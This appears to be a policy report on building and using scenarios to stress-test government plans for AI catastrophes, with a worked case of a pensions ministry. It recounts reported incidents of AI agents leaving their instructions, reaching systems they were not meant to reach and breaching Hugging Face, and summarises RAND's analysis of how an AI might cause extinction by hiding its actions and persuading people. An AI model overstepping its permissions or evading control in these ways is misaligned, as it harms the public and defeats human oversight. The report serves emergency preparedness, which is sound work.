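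Six axes with two ends each give 64 possible futures, and judging that an end of one axis can't occur with an end of another eliminates 16 of them. For example, if officials decide that very capable AI will always be widely used, they exclude the 16 futures in which it exists but few people use it.

The Government Office for Science says that its 2026 scenarios generally assume capable AI will be widely adopted, and admits that this could be wrong if access is restricted or if laws and culture hold organisations back. In all five scenarios, a capability score of 3 or more comes with an adoption score of 4 or 5. But a developer could keep its most capable model inside its own laboratory, and the model could still escape or attack somebody.

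Norway's defence planners lost an even more important case. For a defence study in 2007, they described each possible security challenge by its actor, goal, method and means. Johansen reports that this produced 768 combinations, which the planners reduced to 12 through 176 pairwise checks. They then grouped the 12 into six classes, including terrorist attack and coercive diplomacy.

One of the checks ruled out a state taking military control of all of Norway. The planners thought that only Russia might have a motive, and that Russia could not do it given how long it would take to build up its forces and how NATO could respond. They also considered full control necessary for regime change, so they excluded every combination with regime change as its goal, a quarter of the original 768. They may have judged Russia's capacity correctly, but this was an estimate of likelihood. By treating it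 as a question of consistency, they removed the most severe scenarios before anyone could ask how Norway would cope. Russia attempted both full military control and regime change in Ukraine in 2022, although Ukraine, unlike Norway, was not in NATO.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used the same technique for a set of AI scenarios completed in April 2025. Its team began with 25 factors and kept nine that it considered important for policy and largely independent of each other. Turning each into a yes-or-no question gave 512 combinations.

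The team rejected futures that met three conditions: one developer was at least a year ahead of all others, the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and there was no international safety agreement. All three can hold if the front-runner is Chinese, because an American company that is behind is also "less than 1 year ahead". The first two contradict each other only if the front-runner is American. The filter therefore removed a future in which a Chinese developer has a clear lead, which would surprise many Western governments.

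The team excluded another large group of scenarios, in which the United States and China begin an arms race before AI can greatly speed up AI research. It reasoned that governments would not yet treat the technology as a national security priority. But governments often act on fear of what a rival is about to achieve. Each could put more than $10 billion into a national AI project, which is the centre's own criterion for an arms race, before either had automated any research.

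Third, the centre rejected futures in which powerful models are freely available and cause no large-scale misuse. It accepted that these futures were plausible, but it wanted to keep the set small and thought misuse mattered more to policymakers. This is reasonable for a test of emergency plans. But a minister considering a ban on such models would learn more from the set about the harm a ban might prevent than about the benefits it might destroy.

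Ritchey recommends writing down the reason for each rejection at the time, and separating logical contradictions from judgements about what is practical or desirable. Instead of deleting a pair, a group can also mark it as far-fetched but possible, or as a "wild card". Another warning is against counting an indirect link as a direct one. For example, capable AI replaces workers only if employers use it. A group that has already checked capability against adoption, and adoption against jobs, may remove too many scenarios if it also rules out capable AI with low job losses.

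Officials preparing for a catastrophe should delete only the logically contradictory pairs at this stage. They can keep the far-fetched pairs on a separate list and draw at least one scenario from it.

### Voting, merging and balance

Experts who vote for the most interesting futures will tend to pick dramatic ones. A faulty update to an AI system that stops pension payments for three weeks might do the ministry more damage than a more dramatic event, but few people would choose it as one of five scenarios for AI in 2030. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* similarly presents scenarios chosen partly because they were "thought-provoking". Such scenarios help start a discussion, but a stress test needs scenarios that are likely to make the plan fail.

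Voting does not guarantee variety either. When the Government Office for Science revised its set of five 2023 scenarios, it merged two of them, Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, because they overlapped. Yet their scores had differed by a total of 11 points across the five axes, the second-largest gap between any two scenarios in the set. This was partly because Knife's Edge scored 4 out of 5 for safety, even though it involved an AI system that might be impossible to evaluate fully. The merged scenario, Take-Off, scores 1 for safety. Because scores can make similar scenarios look very different, officials should compare scenarios by how they would affect a plan.

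The choice of participants also affects the result. The Government Office for Science took advice from people at AI companies, including Google DeepMind, while the Centre for Future Generations excluded anyone with direct industry ties from its group of 20 experts to protect its independence. Company staff know more about what is coming but have an interest in how governments see it. Canada's one-day exercise in 2025 included people from business, government and academia, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota. The list of British departments that joined the 2026 workshops omits the Department for Work and Pensions, which would have to pay benefits to anyone who lost a job to AI.

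In 2023 the office deliberately left out futures that were mostly pleasant. For 2026 it added Augmented Growth for balance, and the merger kept the total at five. A balanced set is better for general policy, because a government that prepared only for disasters would miss much of what AI could do for it. But the merger left a serious gap for catastrophe tests. Unpredictable Advanced AI had scored 5 for both capability and access, meaning that highly capable models were openly available, and no 2026 future has that combination. Developers in Take-Off have highly capable models but have stopped releasing them, while the openly available models in Open Frontier have the lowest level of capability. A department preparing for a biological attack by amateurs with expert-level AI would have to write that scenario itself.

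Even Take-Off stops short of a catastrophe. By 2030 the AI system has the means to cause severe harm but has not yet used them, and the office leaves the worst outcomes to its outlook for 2040. The scenario is a good reason for officials to think about prevention, but it contains no disaster for them to respond to.

A balanced set without likelihoods can also mislead a team that counts the futures in which a plan works. Suppose closing the pensions ministry's second payment route would save £100 million in four of the five futures but lead to a net loss of £1 billion in Take-Off. If all five were equally likely, the ministry would lose £120 million on average, and it would expect a loss whenever the chance of Take-Off is above about 9%. A team that only counts futures would miss this because it ignores the size of the loss, which is the main reason for preparing for catastrophes.

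### Leaving out the government's own response

Both British sets exclude new policies from the UK government. The Government Office for Science explains that policymakers can add a policy to each future and see what difference it makes. If the scenarios already included a new AI regulator, for instance, nobody could use them to test whether Britain needed one. The office calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

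The rule is hard to follow consistently. In Augmented Growth, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have established shared safety standards for the most capable AI systems. Britain is a member, so its government must have taken part. A team using this scenario to test the value of joining such an agreement would find that Britain had already joined.

In a fast-moving disaster, the response affects what happens next. If the ministry cuts off its payment supplier to stop an AI agent from spreading, it may protect other organisations but delay the pensions. A scenario that leaves out the response would miss that harm. Officials can leave the response out of the opening events, but they should mark the points where a decision would change later events.

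The exclusion is connected to one of the limitations that the Government Office for Science admits. Public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if a loss of trust led governments to step in, but the scenarios leave such intervention out. The office also concedes that:

- the six uncertainties do not focus on social effects such as loneliness and inequality;
- the scenarios concentrate on how many jobs disappear and say less about the quality of those that remain;
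- shortages of computing power, data or energy might hold AI back in many of the futures;
- the effects of automation on productivity and growth remain uncertain;
- the futures with very capable AI rely on expert judgement, because measurements of software tasks say little about messier kinds of work.

The six uncertainties also leave out how well hospitals, payment systems or power networks could withstand a failure, which matters for catastrophe planning. Two countries could score the same on all six, yet the one that had kept its paper records and trained staff would suffer far less from a failure.

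### Other ways to choose

The simplest alternative is to prepare for one worst case. This is inexpensive and easy to remember, and it may be enough when one danger matters far more than the rest. NATO countries planned this way against the Soviet Union, then moved to a wider range of scenarios after its collapse. For AI, relying on a single case is risky because the possible causes of a catastrophe are so varied. A ministry that prepares only for an attack might defend itself well against intruders but have nobody who can process a claim by hand when its own AI system malfunctions.

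A two-by-two grid describes a future for each combination of answers to two important questions. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) asked whether advanced AI systems will be conscious and whether society will believe that they are. They judged the worst of the four futures to be the one in which AI is conscious and people wrongly believe it is not, a danger they would have missed if they had considered only one of the questions.

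The grid is easy to explain but leaves out a lot. Officials could make 15 different grids from the six British uncertainties, depending on which two they picked. Each box would contain 16 of the 64 combinations of extremes, so whoever wrote its story would have to settle the other four uncertainties, perhaps without noticing.

The Centre for Future Generations also introduces its scenarios with two questions: whether AI research accelerates or slows, and whether one actor or many control the technology. But it offers five futures with two endings each. In one, Plateau, progress has slowed by 2027, and a leading company makes a last attempt with a huge training run. In one ending, the attempt disappoints and society has time to adapt. In the other, it succeeds and a rival releases a similar model. A research collective then breaks that model's safeguards, and criminals use the uncensored versions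 for mass hacking. The shared beginning helps readers see which event made the difference, but ten endings are far more than most teams can test properly.

Analysts can also trace threat pathways, the steps by which a particular actor could cause harm. A pathway to a biological attack might start with a group's first questions to an AI model, continue with buying materials and growing the pathogen, and end with its release. The government could intervene at each step. The approach works well where there is evidence about attackers, but it tends to miss accidents. Of the 12 combinations that passed Norway's filter, the only one that involves a business is crime for profit. None covers an AI company whose agent damages a power network by mistake.

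Scenario discovery, which researchers at RAND helped develop, uses simulation to find the conditions under which a plan fails. Suppose the pensions ministry builds a computer model of its payments and runs it 10,000 times, varying how long the supplier is down, how many other organisations need help and how soon the ministry learns of the problem. Pensions arrive late in 1,200 runs. An algorithm then searches for a simple description of those failures. It might find that 1,000 of them occur in the 1,500 runs where the supplier is down for more than five days and over 300 organisations need help at once. This description covers 83% of the failures, and two-thirds of the runs that fit it are failures, so it makes a good scenario for the ministry to write up.

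With this method, nobody has to guess in advance which future is most dangerous to the plan. But it can only find failures that the model can represent. If the modellers assume the backup always works, none of the 10,000 runs will show it failing. It's also difficult to model an AI system that changes its behaviour in response to the defenders.

Where no good model exists, officials can do something similar by hand with a reverse stress test. Johansen describes a closely related method called "backward logic". He argues that the usual reasoning from causes to effects works poorly for wars and other sudden breaks, because few of them follow from visible trends.

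For AI catastrophes, it is best to start by working backward from failure, because this ties every scenario to a plan that somebody is responsible for. But officials can only imagine the failures of systems they already know, so they can use the six British uncertainties to look for gaps. For example, if all the ministry's scenarios involve very capable AI in wide use, it should add one in which mediocre AI is widely used and another in which a very capable system has never been used outside the laboratory that built it.

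## Writing a scenario in enough detail to test a plan

In Open Frontier, one of the Government Office for Science's five futures, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems. To test the pensions ministry's plan, someone has to turn that into a specific event by deciding which system goes wrong, whom it affects, who notices first and how long the ministry has before people run out of money.

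Suppose officials settle on this invented case. A foreign developer sells an AI agent service to 400 public bodies and firms, including the supplier that runs the ministry's payment software. The agents begin to act outside their instructions, and nobody notices for 36 hours. The government then has 14 days to restore essential services.

To become a script, this outline also needs a trigger, a chain of events, a timetable and a note of what officials know and what they have got wrong at each point. Planners can then use the script to work out what their plan must handle.

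### From hazard to harm

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from safety-critical industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It calls for scenarios that name the hazard, the conditions that must already be in place, the events in causal order, the safeguards that could work or fail along the way, and the final harm. If a scenario leaves out the safeguards, planners can't see from it where someone could have stopped the harm.

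Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lays out a chain from hazard to event to consequence for each of six risks. For cyberattack, the hazard is a model with offensive capabilities, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure. Developers could break the chain early by limiting what the model can do. Possible victims could improve their defences, and governments could limit the damage from a successful attack.

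Some risks are hard to script this way. Chin's chain for environmental harm has no single event, because emissions from data centres build up over years. In the chain for international conflict, almost any event could set off a war, so officials would have to choose one before they could test a plan.

The invented agent failure has six steps:

| Step | What could break the chain |
|---|---|
| The agents have wide permissions at 400 customers | Customers restrict what the agents can change |
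| After an update, the agents act outside their instructions | The developer tries the update on a few customers first |
| The agents alter accounts and records for 36 hours | The developer or its customers monitor the agents as they work |
| Staff cannot log in or trust their records | Customers keep separate copies of their records |
| Payments and hospital appointments stop | Staff switch to manual procedures |
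| People go without money or treatment | The government makes emergency payments |

The ministry has little influence over the first three steps, so a test of its plan should begin after those safeguards have failed. Engineers make the same division in a "bow-tie" diagram, which puts an event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the event is a loss of control over a powerful AI agent. The safeguards on the left include tests for abnormal behaviour. Shutdown protocols and a prepared incident response are on the right, the side that a government stress test mostly examines.

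*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists hazardous states that can help set the conditions at the start of the script. They include AI systems with more permissions than their task requires, events that move faster than overseers can detect and stop them, and dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown. All three apply here. The last creates the hardest decision, because if the developer turns off the agents, customers who rely on them will also suffer.

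For a reverse stress test, officials can set out the causes of a failure in a fault tree. Suppose the ministry will miss its payments if the supplier is down and, in addition, either the backup is down or nobody has the authority to switch to it:

Missed payments = supplier down AND (backup down OR no authority)

This gives two minimal combinations that are enough to cause the failure:

(supplier down AND backup down) OR (supplier down AND no authority)

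Giving a duty officer the authority to switch removes the second combination at almost no cost. The first combination remains, so the script should specify whether the same agents work for both the supplier and the company that hosts the backup.

### Anchoring the script in the summer 2026 incidents

If officials think a script is far-fetched, they may spend the session arguing about it. Each important figure should therefore have a source or be clearly labeled as a guess.

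The closest evidence for the invented case comes from the summer of 2026. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament by the UK's AI minister on 7 September, describes incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In each one, operators gave an AI agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no human involvement. Some agents gained access to real systems that their operators had not meant them to reach. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days. Some also tried to get people to do things the operators had never intended.

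All the incidents arose in testing or development. In some, the operators had deliberately reduced the safeguards or set tasks that could not be completed as instructed. Some models still treated their environment as a simulation after they had reached the real internet. Narayan concludes that existing best-practice controls and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

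Yet Narayan also notes that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. Both statements can be true if the missing controls were those that should have contained the agents. The ministry could likewise meet every standard for its own network and still be harmed because a developer abroad failed to contain an agent.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) provides some timings from its own cyber test. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on the morning of 28 July. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases the outcome had depended on an attentive person rather than a technical barrier. The 10 in 122 figure is not a reliable estimate of how often agents would misbehave in ordinary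 use, because AISI had switched off some of the developers' filters and allowed internet access.

Establishing who was responsible took longer in the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, OpenAI realised only on 20 July that this was the incident it was itself investigating, after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some compromised credentials and learned that the company had already done so. Paganini's (2026) summary of Reuters reporting says that more than a week passed between the start of the agent's activity and OpenAI's discovery.

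The script's 36-hour delay is therefore fairly mild. It is defensible because 400 customers have more chances to notice a problem than one research team does, but officials should also try a version with an eight-day delay.

The evidence for the trigger is weaker. AISI saw no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing, and experts interviewed by Scientific American disagree about how much the incidents show. One of them objects to calling the agents rogue: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more concerned that agents from several developers chose routes their operators had not authorised. Officials can label the trigger an assumption and still use the script, because the ministry would face much the same disruption if an ordinary software fault locked out its supplier's staff.

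Each source should also have a date beside it, because capabilities change quickly. Narayan cites AISI tests showing that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. In December the NCSC, the UK's cyber agency, published a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### The invented script, hour by hour

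The script starts at 9 p.m. on a Friday, when few people are at work. The developer's country is eight hours behind.

| Hour | What has happened | What officials know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Friday, 9 p.m.) | After an update, agents start closing staff accounts and changing records without instructions | Nothing |
| 12 (Saturday, 9 a.m.) | The agents have affected 70 customers | Nothing; one council has logged a locked account as an ordinary fault |
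| 36 (Sunday, 9 a.m.) | The agents have affected 160 customers | A hospital reports that its staff cannot log in, and the cyber agency suspects criminals |
| 42 (Sunday, 3 p.m.) | The developer confirms that its agents are responsible | The source of the problem, but not which customers it affects |
| 48 (Sunday, 9 p.m.) | The agents have affected 180 customers, and the developer offers to shut down the service | A shutdown would stop the changes but halt the agents' work at all 400 customers |
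| 60 (Monday, 9 a.m.) | Offices reopen; without a shutdown, the total has reached 200 | Ninety customers have reported problems, some of them unrelated |
| 84 (Tuesday, 9 a.m.) | Pensions are due | The payment supplier cannot confirm that its list of payments is correct |
| 372 (Sunday, 9 a.m.) | The 14 days since the hospital's report have run out | Which essential services are working again |

Only the organisers see the middle column. Officials do not know on Sunday evening that 220 customers are unaffected, so they have to treat all 400 as possible victims.

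The two columns should differ most where a mistake would change what officials do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental losses of control, which call for automatic cut-offs, from adversarial ones, which call for progressively stronger measures. At hour 36, officials cannot tell whether they face an accidental loss of control, an adversarial one or a criminal attack. If the cyber agency assumes criminals are responsible, it may spend hours looking for an intruder while the agents keep using permissions that customers gave them. Other exercises rely on similar uncertainty. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory.

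The first messages to officials should be realistically incomplete. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a good model. The company had confirmed unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials and had found no evidence of tampering with its public models, but it did not yet know whether the breach had affected customer data. In the script, the payment supplier might similarly confirm on Monday that the agents have changed some staff accounts, but be unable to say whether they have changed any pensioners' bank details.

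Organisers can leave out uncertainties that would not affect a decision. AISI still can't be sure when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world, but the ministry does not need to know this to decide whether to pay pensions by another route. The ministry does need to know whether the agents will stop when the developer shuts down the service, and in this version they do. A harsher version, in which they keep running on other computers, would test the government's response to a full loss of control.

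The organisers also need to prepare for different decisions, and an event tree, which works forward from a starting event, helps them do so. The government might accept or refuse the shutdown, the ministry might keep or cut off its payment supplier, and the backup might work or fail. These three two-way branches give eight endings. The organisers can write one in full and keep short notes on the rest, so they can continue if officials do something unexpected.

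### From the script to planning assumptions

Suppose 60 of the affected customers provide essential services, and that a team of five specialists needs seven days to check and rebuild the systems of each one. The total work is:

60 × 5 × 7 = 2,100 specialist-days

If the teams start at once, each can restore two organisations in 14 days, so the government needs 30 teams, or 150 specialists. But if officials take two days to find out which organisations need help, each team has only 12 days left and can restore only one. The delay doubles the requirement to 60 teams, or 300 specialists.

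The result depends heavily on the seven-day estimate. If each job took six days, a team could finish two in the remaining 12 days, and 150 specialists would again be enough. Planners should therefore check the estimate against real recoveries before they debate the rest of the script. They should also check whether larger teams could work faster, since the calculation assumes they could not.

The planning assumptions for the invented case are then:

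- the government can contact all 400 customers within a day of the first report;
- it can call on 300 specialists for 12 days;
- the ministry can pay pensions for 14 days without its usual supplier;
- someone is available at any hour with the authority to accept or refuse the shutdown.

The ministry can plan for the third on its own, but the others depend largely on the rest of government. In the UK, that work is at an early stage. Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and the other to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), an October press release, warns that a major incident of this kind could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Officials were still working out how to respond to one.

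### Checking the upper limit on severity

Writers can easily make a scenario more severe by adding another disaster, so they need a way to check that it is still possible. Researchers at RAND did this for the most extreme case, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

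They examined three means:

- **Nuclear weapons.** The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with them. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are so numerous and widely dispersed.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. An AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The researchers could not determine whether extinction was likely but could not rule it out.
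- **Geoengineering.** Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and a few hundred megatons could make it uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), but leaves it unclear what part AI would play.

In every scenario, the AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer concludes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

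These findings do not set a firm upper limit on the harm, because failing to find a route to extinction through nuclear war is only limited evidence that none exists. The RAND researchers also acknowledge that an attacker might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill everybody. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a critique on the web forum LessWrong, argues that an AI which already controlled a population could take as long as it liked. This is a reasonable objection to judging each method by how quickly it could work, but it assumes the AI could gain and keep such control, which is much of what the four requirements cover.

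Extinction is also too high a threshold for most government plans. The RAND team deliberately excluded global catastrophes and societal collapse that would not kill everyone, yet either would overwhelm a pensions ministry. Officials can still use the same approach at a smaller scale by asking what would physically have to be true for the scenario to get worse.

In the invented case, the agents can lock staff out of only the systems they can reach. If they used only the permissions they already had, they could affect at most the 400 customers. But the summer incidents show that agents can break into other organisations, so the figure of 400 is a choice about how severe to make the scenario. A script with 4,000 victims would need an explanation of how the agents reached the other 3,600 before anyone stopped them. The 14 days are also a choice, and officials should check how long hospitals and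 pensioners could manage without the affected services.

### How much detail to include and publish

A more detailed script allows a stricter test. For example, if the script has the hospital call when the developer's office is closed, the ministry finds out whether its plan includes an emergency number. US scenarios for terrorism insurance are specific enough for insurers to calculate their losses. But a more detailed script also covers fewer of the ways a crisis could happen, even though the detail can make it seem more likely to readers.

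Chin deals with this by describing each risk in two ways. The first is a set of general characteristics, such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether it came from one AI system or several, which help identify measures that would be useful in many cases. The second is a step-by-step chain that shows where to intervene in a particular case, though Chin acknowledges that each chain is only one of many possible scenarios.

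Officials can make a similar division by keeping the consequences fixed and changing the cause. The script's essential features are that 400 organisations lose trust in a shared service at the same time, the developer is abroad, and nobody knows who is affected. The cause could equally be a faulty update or a criminal who has taken over the service. If the ministry's plan works for one cause and fails for another, the specific cause should stay in the script. The writers can keep it general if officials would respond the same way to every cause.

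Inventing a product also makes a script easier to reuse. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France built around FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals exploit. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack and a simulated US National Security Council committee has to respond. Scripts like these can show how different groups handle the same problem, but to check whether a particular ministry can reach its payment supplier on a Sunday, the writers have to add that ministry's real contacts and contracts.

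Those local details are often the most dangerous to publish. An attacker would learn little from reading that 400 organisations lost a service for two weeks, but could learn a lot from the name of the supplier whose failure would stop every pension payment. In biological scenarios, a precise chain from hazard to harm could also serve as instructions for an attack. To test its plan, a hospital needs to know how many patients will arrive, how soon and with what symptoms. It doesn't need to know how anyone made the pathogen, so the writers should leave that out of even the restricted script.

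Keeping everything secret would also cause harm. The 400 customers cannot prepare for a shutdown if they only learn on the day that one is possible. AISI published its account of the July incident so that others could learn from it. It first told GitHub, the software platform where the agents had been active, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind. A government could similarly fix the weaknesses that are cheapest to fix, then publish the consequences, the timetable and the general planning assumptions. It could give suppliers the details that concern them and share the list of remaining weaknesses only with the people who have to fix them.

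## Running the test on plans and institutions

Officials who have chosen and written their scenarios can test a plan in three ways. In a desk test, a small team compares the plan with each scenario on paper. This takes a few days and suits policies that will run for years. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would make the decisions play through the scenario, which is a better way to learn whether they would agree on who is in charge. A reverse stress test measures how severe a scenario must be before the plan fails.

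Officials should write down a pass mark before the test begins. For the pensions ministry, the mark might be that no pension arrives more than two days late. Otherwise, if pensions arrive four days late in the test, the team can decide afterwards that four days is tolerable.

### Testing a policy at a desk

The Government Office for Science recommends six actions to departments that use its five AI futures: Ask, Plan, Test, Consider, Discuss and Identify. Suppose a ministry is about to sign a ten-year contract for AI agents to handle benefit claims, and the plan passes the test if no claim waits more than a month for a decision.

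For Ask, the team works out how it would meet this objective in each future and what would become easier or harder. For Test, it looks for the futures in which the contract fails. The conditions in the table below come from the office's scenarios, and the remedies are illustrative.

| Future | Conditions that affect the contract | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Many start-ups collapse in 2028, and agents still need people to step in | Right to switch supplier; trained staff |
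| Open Frontier | Cheap open models can do most jobs, and attackers generally outpace defenders | Right to switch supplier; trained staff |
| Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most tasks, and systems are mostly secure | None needed |
| Transformation Economy | Access to the best systems depends partly on foreign policy, and unemployment rises | Right to switch supplier; room for more claims |
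| Take-Off | People approve AI decisions they barely understand, and only half of displaced workers find new jobs | Trained staff; room for more claims |

The office advises teams to look for remedies that recur across the futures, and to separate what they can do now from what depends on other people. Trained staff would help in three of the five futures, and the ministry can keep them without anyone's permission. The right to switch would also help in three, but the supplier has to agree to it, so the ministry should ask for it before signing.

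For Plan, the team chooses what to monitor so it can tell which future is approaching. It might track how many claims the agents pass to a human, or how much cheaper the open models are. For Identify, it lists the good and bad features of each future and asks whether its own proposal makes any of them more likely. For example, if every department hired the same supplier, they would help create the concentrated market of Transformation Economy. For Consider and Discuss, the team asks which future would be best for the country and how other people, such as claimants or foreign officials, would see it. These two steps help set a direction, but they don't test whether a plan fails.

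The office also recommends backcasting, in which a team describes the future it wants in 2030 and works back to the present. The ministry might want agents to handle most claims while its staff remain able to take over within a day. It would then have to rehearse a full takeover in 2029, receive its records in a usable format by 2028, and put both requirements in the contract now. The team turns these steps into a roadmap, marking which ones the government controls and which it can only influence. Someone outside the team should then test the roadmap, because the team has assumed that every step succeeds.

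A third exercise adds a shock, which can be a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an unexpected event. One of the office's examples is a policy that relies on AI systems passing agreed safety checks. The policy might not work because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system in every use. The ministry could suppose that its agents passed every check but still began to reject valid claims.

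The Department of Health and Social Care asked the same questions about each of its three chosen scenarios, which made them easier to compare. It asked first about readiness, economic value and competitiveness, then about the effects on services, patients, staff and equity. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, and used their answers to refine the scenarios. But the published case study does not name any health policy that failed in any scenario, so it is a better guide to adapting scenarios than to testing a plan.

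### Writing a story in which the policy works

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, describes a different kind of desk test in its essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Anyone making a proposal has to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone involved has already done whatever best serves their own interests.

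Suppose the proposal is a law that lets the government order a developer to shut down an agent service within an hour. In the invented agent failure, the government could use this power on Sunday evening. But all 400 customers would lose the agents' work, including the 220 whose systems are unaffected. Hospital managers would urge ministers to wait. The developer, worried about losing customers, would have a reason to say a fix was nearly ready. While ministers hesitated, the agents would go on changing records. The author can write a good ending only if the hospitals can work without the agents, so the law also needs to require manual procedures.

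The AI Futures Project found a similar gap in one of its own plans. It wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had a system that could program better than any human. But each country would need technology to verify that the other was complying, and much of it did not exist. The group added a crash programme to an earlier part of the story to develop this technology, and changed its view of what governments should do now.

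It is less convincing on legal liability for AI developers. In its example, an American company is two months ahead of a Chinese rival and does not know whether its best system is safe. The prospect of a lawsuit would probably not decide what the company does next. But if the main danger is criminals misusing a model that is already on sale, a developer that expects to pay for the damage has a good reason to add safeguards. The group accepts that liability may help slightly. For modest policies like this, it suggests asking how much the scenario's writer had to change the most likely course of events before the policy made a difference.

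This is a low bar, because the author needs only one story in which the proposal works, whereas a stress test looks for the ones in which it fails. The group compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client should demand but not treat as enough reason to award the contract. Officials should therefore do this test first. An afternoon of writing may eliminate a proposal that would otherwise take a day of senior officials' time.

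One reader of the essay objected that leaders often act out of pride or on a whim, so a scenario in which everyone follows their interests could mislead. The essay allows for such behaviour if the scenario's writer explains it. It would be sensible to test a government plan against one scenario in which the other side acts rationally and one in which it does not.

### Putting the decision-makers in a room

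A desk test cannot show whether ministers would order the shutdown. For that, officials have to make the decision under time pressure, with incomplete information and colleagues who disagree.

In the exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In the first turn, criminals were using the fictional model FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had funded and publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting that the government had made a mistake. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. Ministers had some influence over FlowGPT's developer, but that influence didn't help them deal with the new model.

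Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The two reports share two authors, so they are not fully independent, but the exercises add evidence that the lack of thresholds delays the response.

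A threshold can also be badly designed. Suppose the government in the invented agent failure had agreed to declare an emergency once 50 organisations reported the same fault. The agents affect 160 customers by Sunday morning, but most offices are closed, and the reports might not reach 50 until Monday at 9 a.m. If confirmation from the developer were enough, the emergency would start at 3 p.m. on Sunday, 18 hours earlier. The government should act on whichever trigger comes first, because a developer may be slow to confirm that its agents are responsible.

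The officials in the European exercises also wanted systematic reviews of cyberdefences. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide whom to help first. The officials' third priority was independent technical capacity, because governments had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was.

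The evidence for these three priorities is uneven. The organisers watched the officials lose time over the threshold. But they had also written a script in which the government had no reliable way to assess the model, and the officials, unsurprisingly, asked for one. AISI, which helped to develop the exercises, evaluates models for the British government and has an interest in that conclusion. The recommendation may still be right. A government could check it by running the script with and without an independent assessment of the model to see whether the officials decide differently.

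The officials disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence only with a small group of trusted allies or widely, even with potential adversaries. They found specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence.

### RAND's loss-of-control exercises

Smith and colleagues ran their rogue-agent scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times in 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation, and a facilitator playing the president's national security adviser led the discussion. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own, were spreading worldwide, and had begun to take over factories.

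The players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they might want China in a broad coalition. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they would need China's close cooperation at once to lock down networks, which they could hardly ask for while mobilising against it.

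The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They called these "no-regret" options, although isolating a data centre that turns out to be clean can do a lot of damage. They also found that they did not know which systems they could shut down separately, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible.

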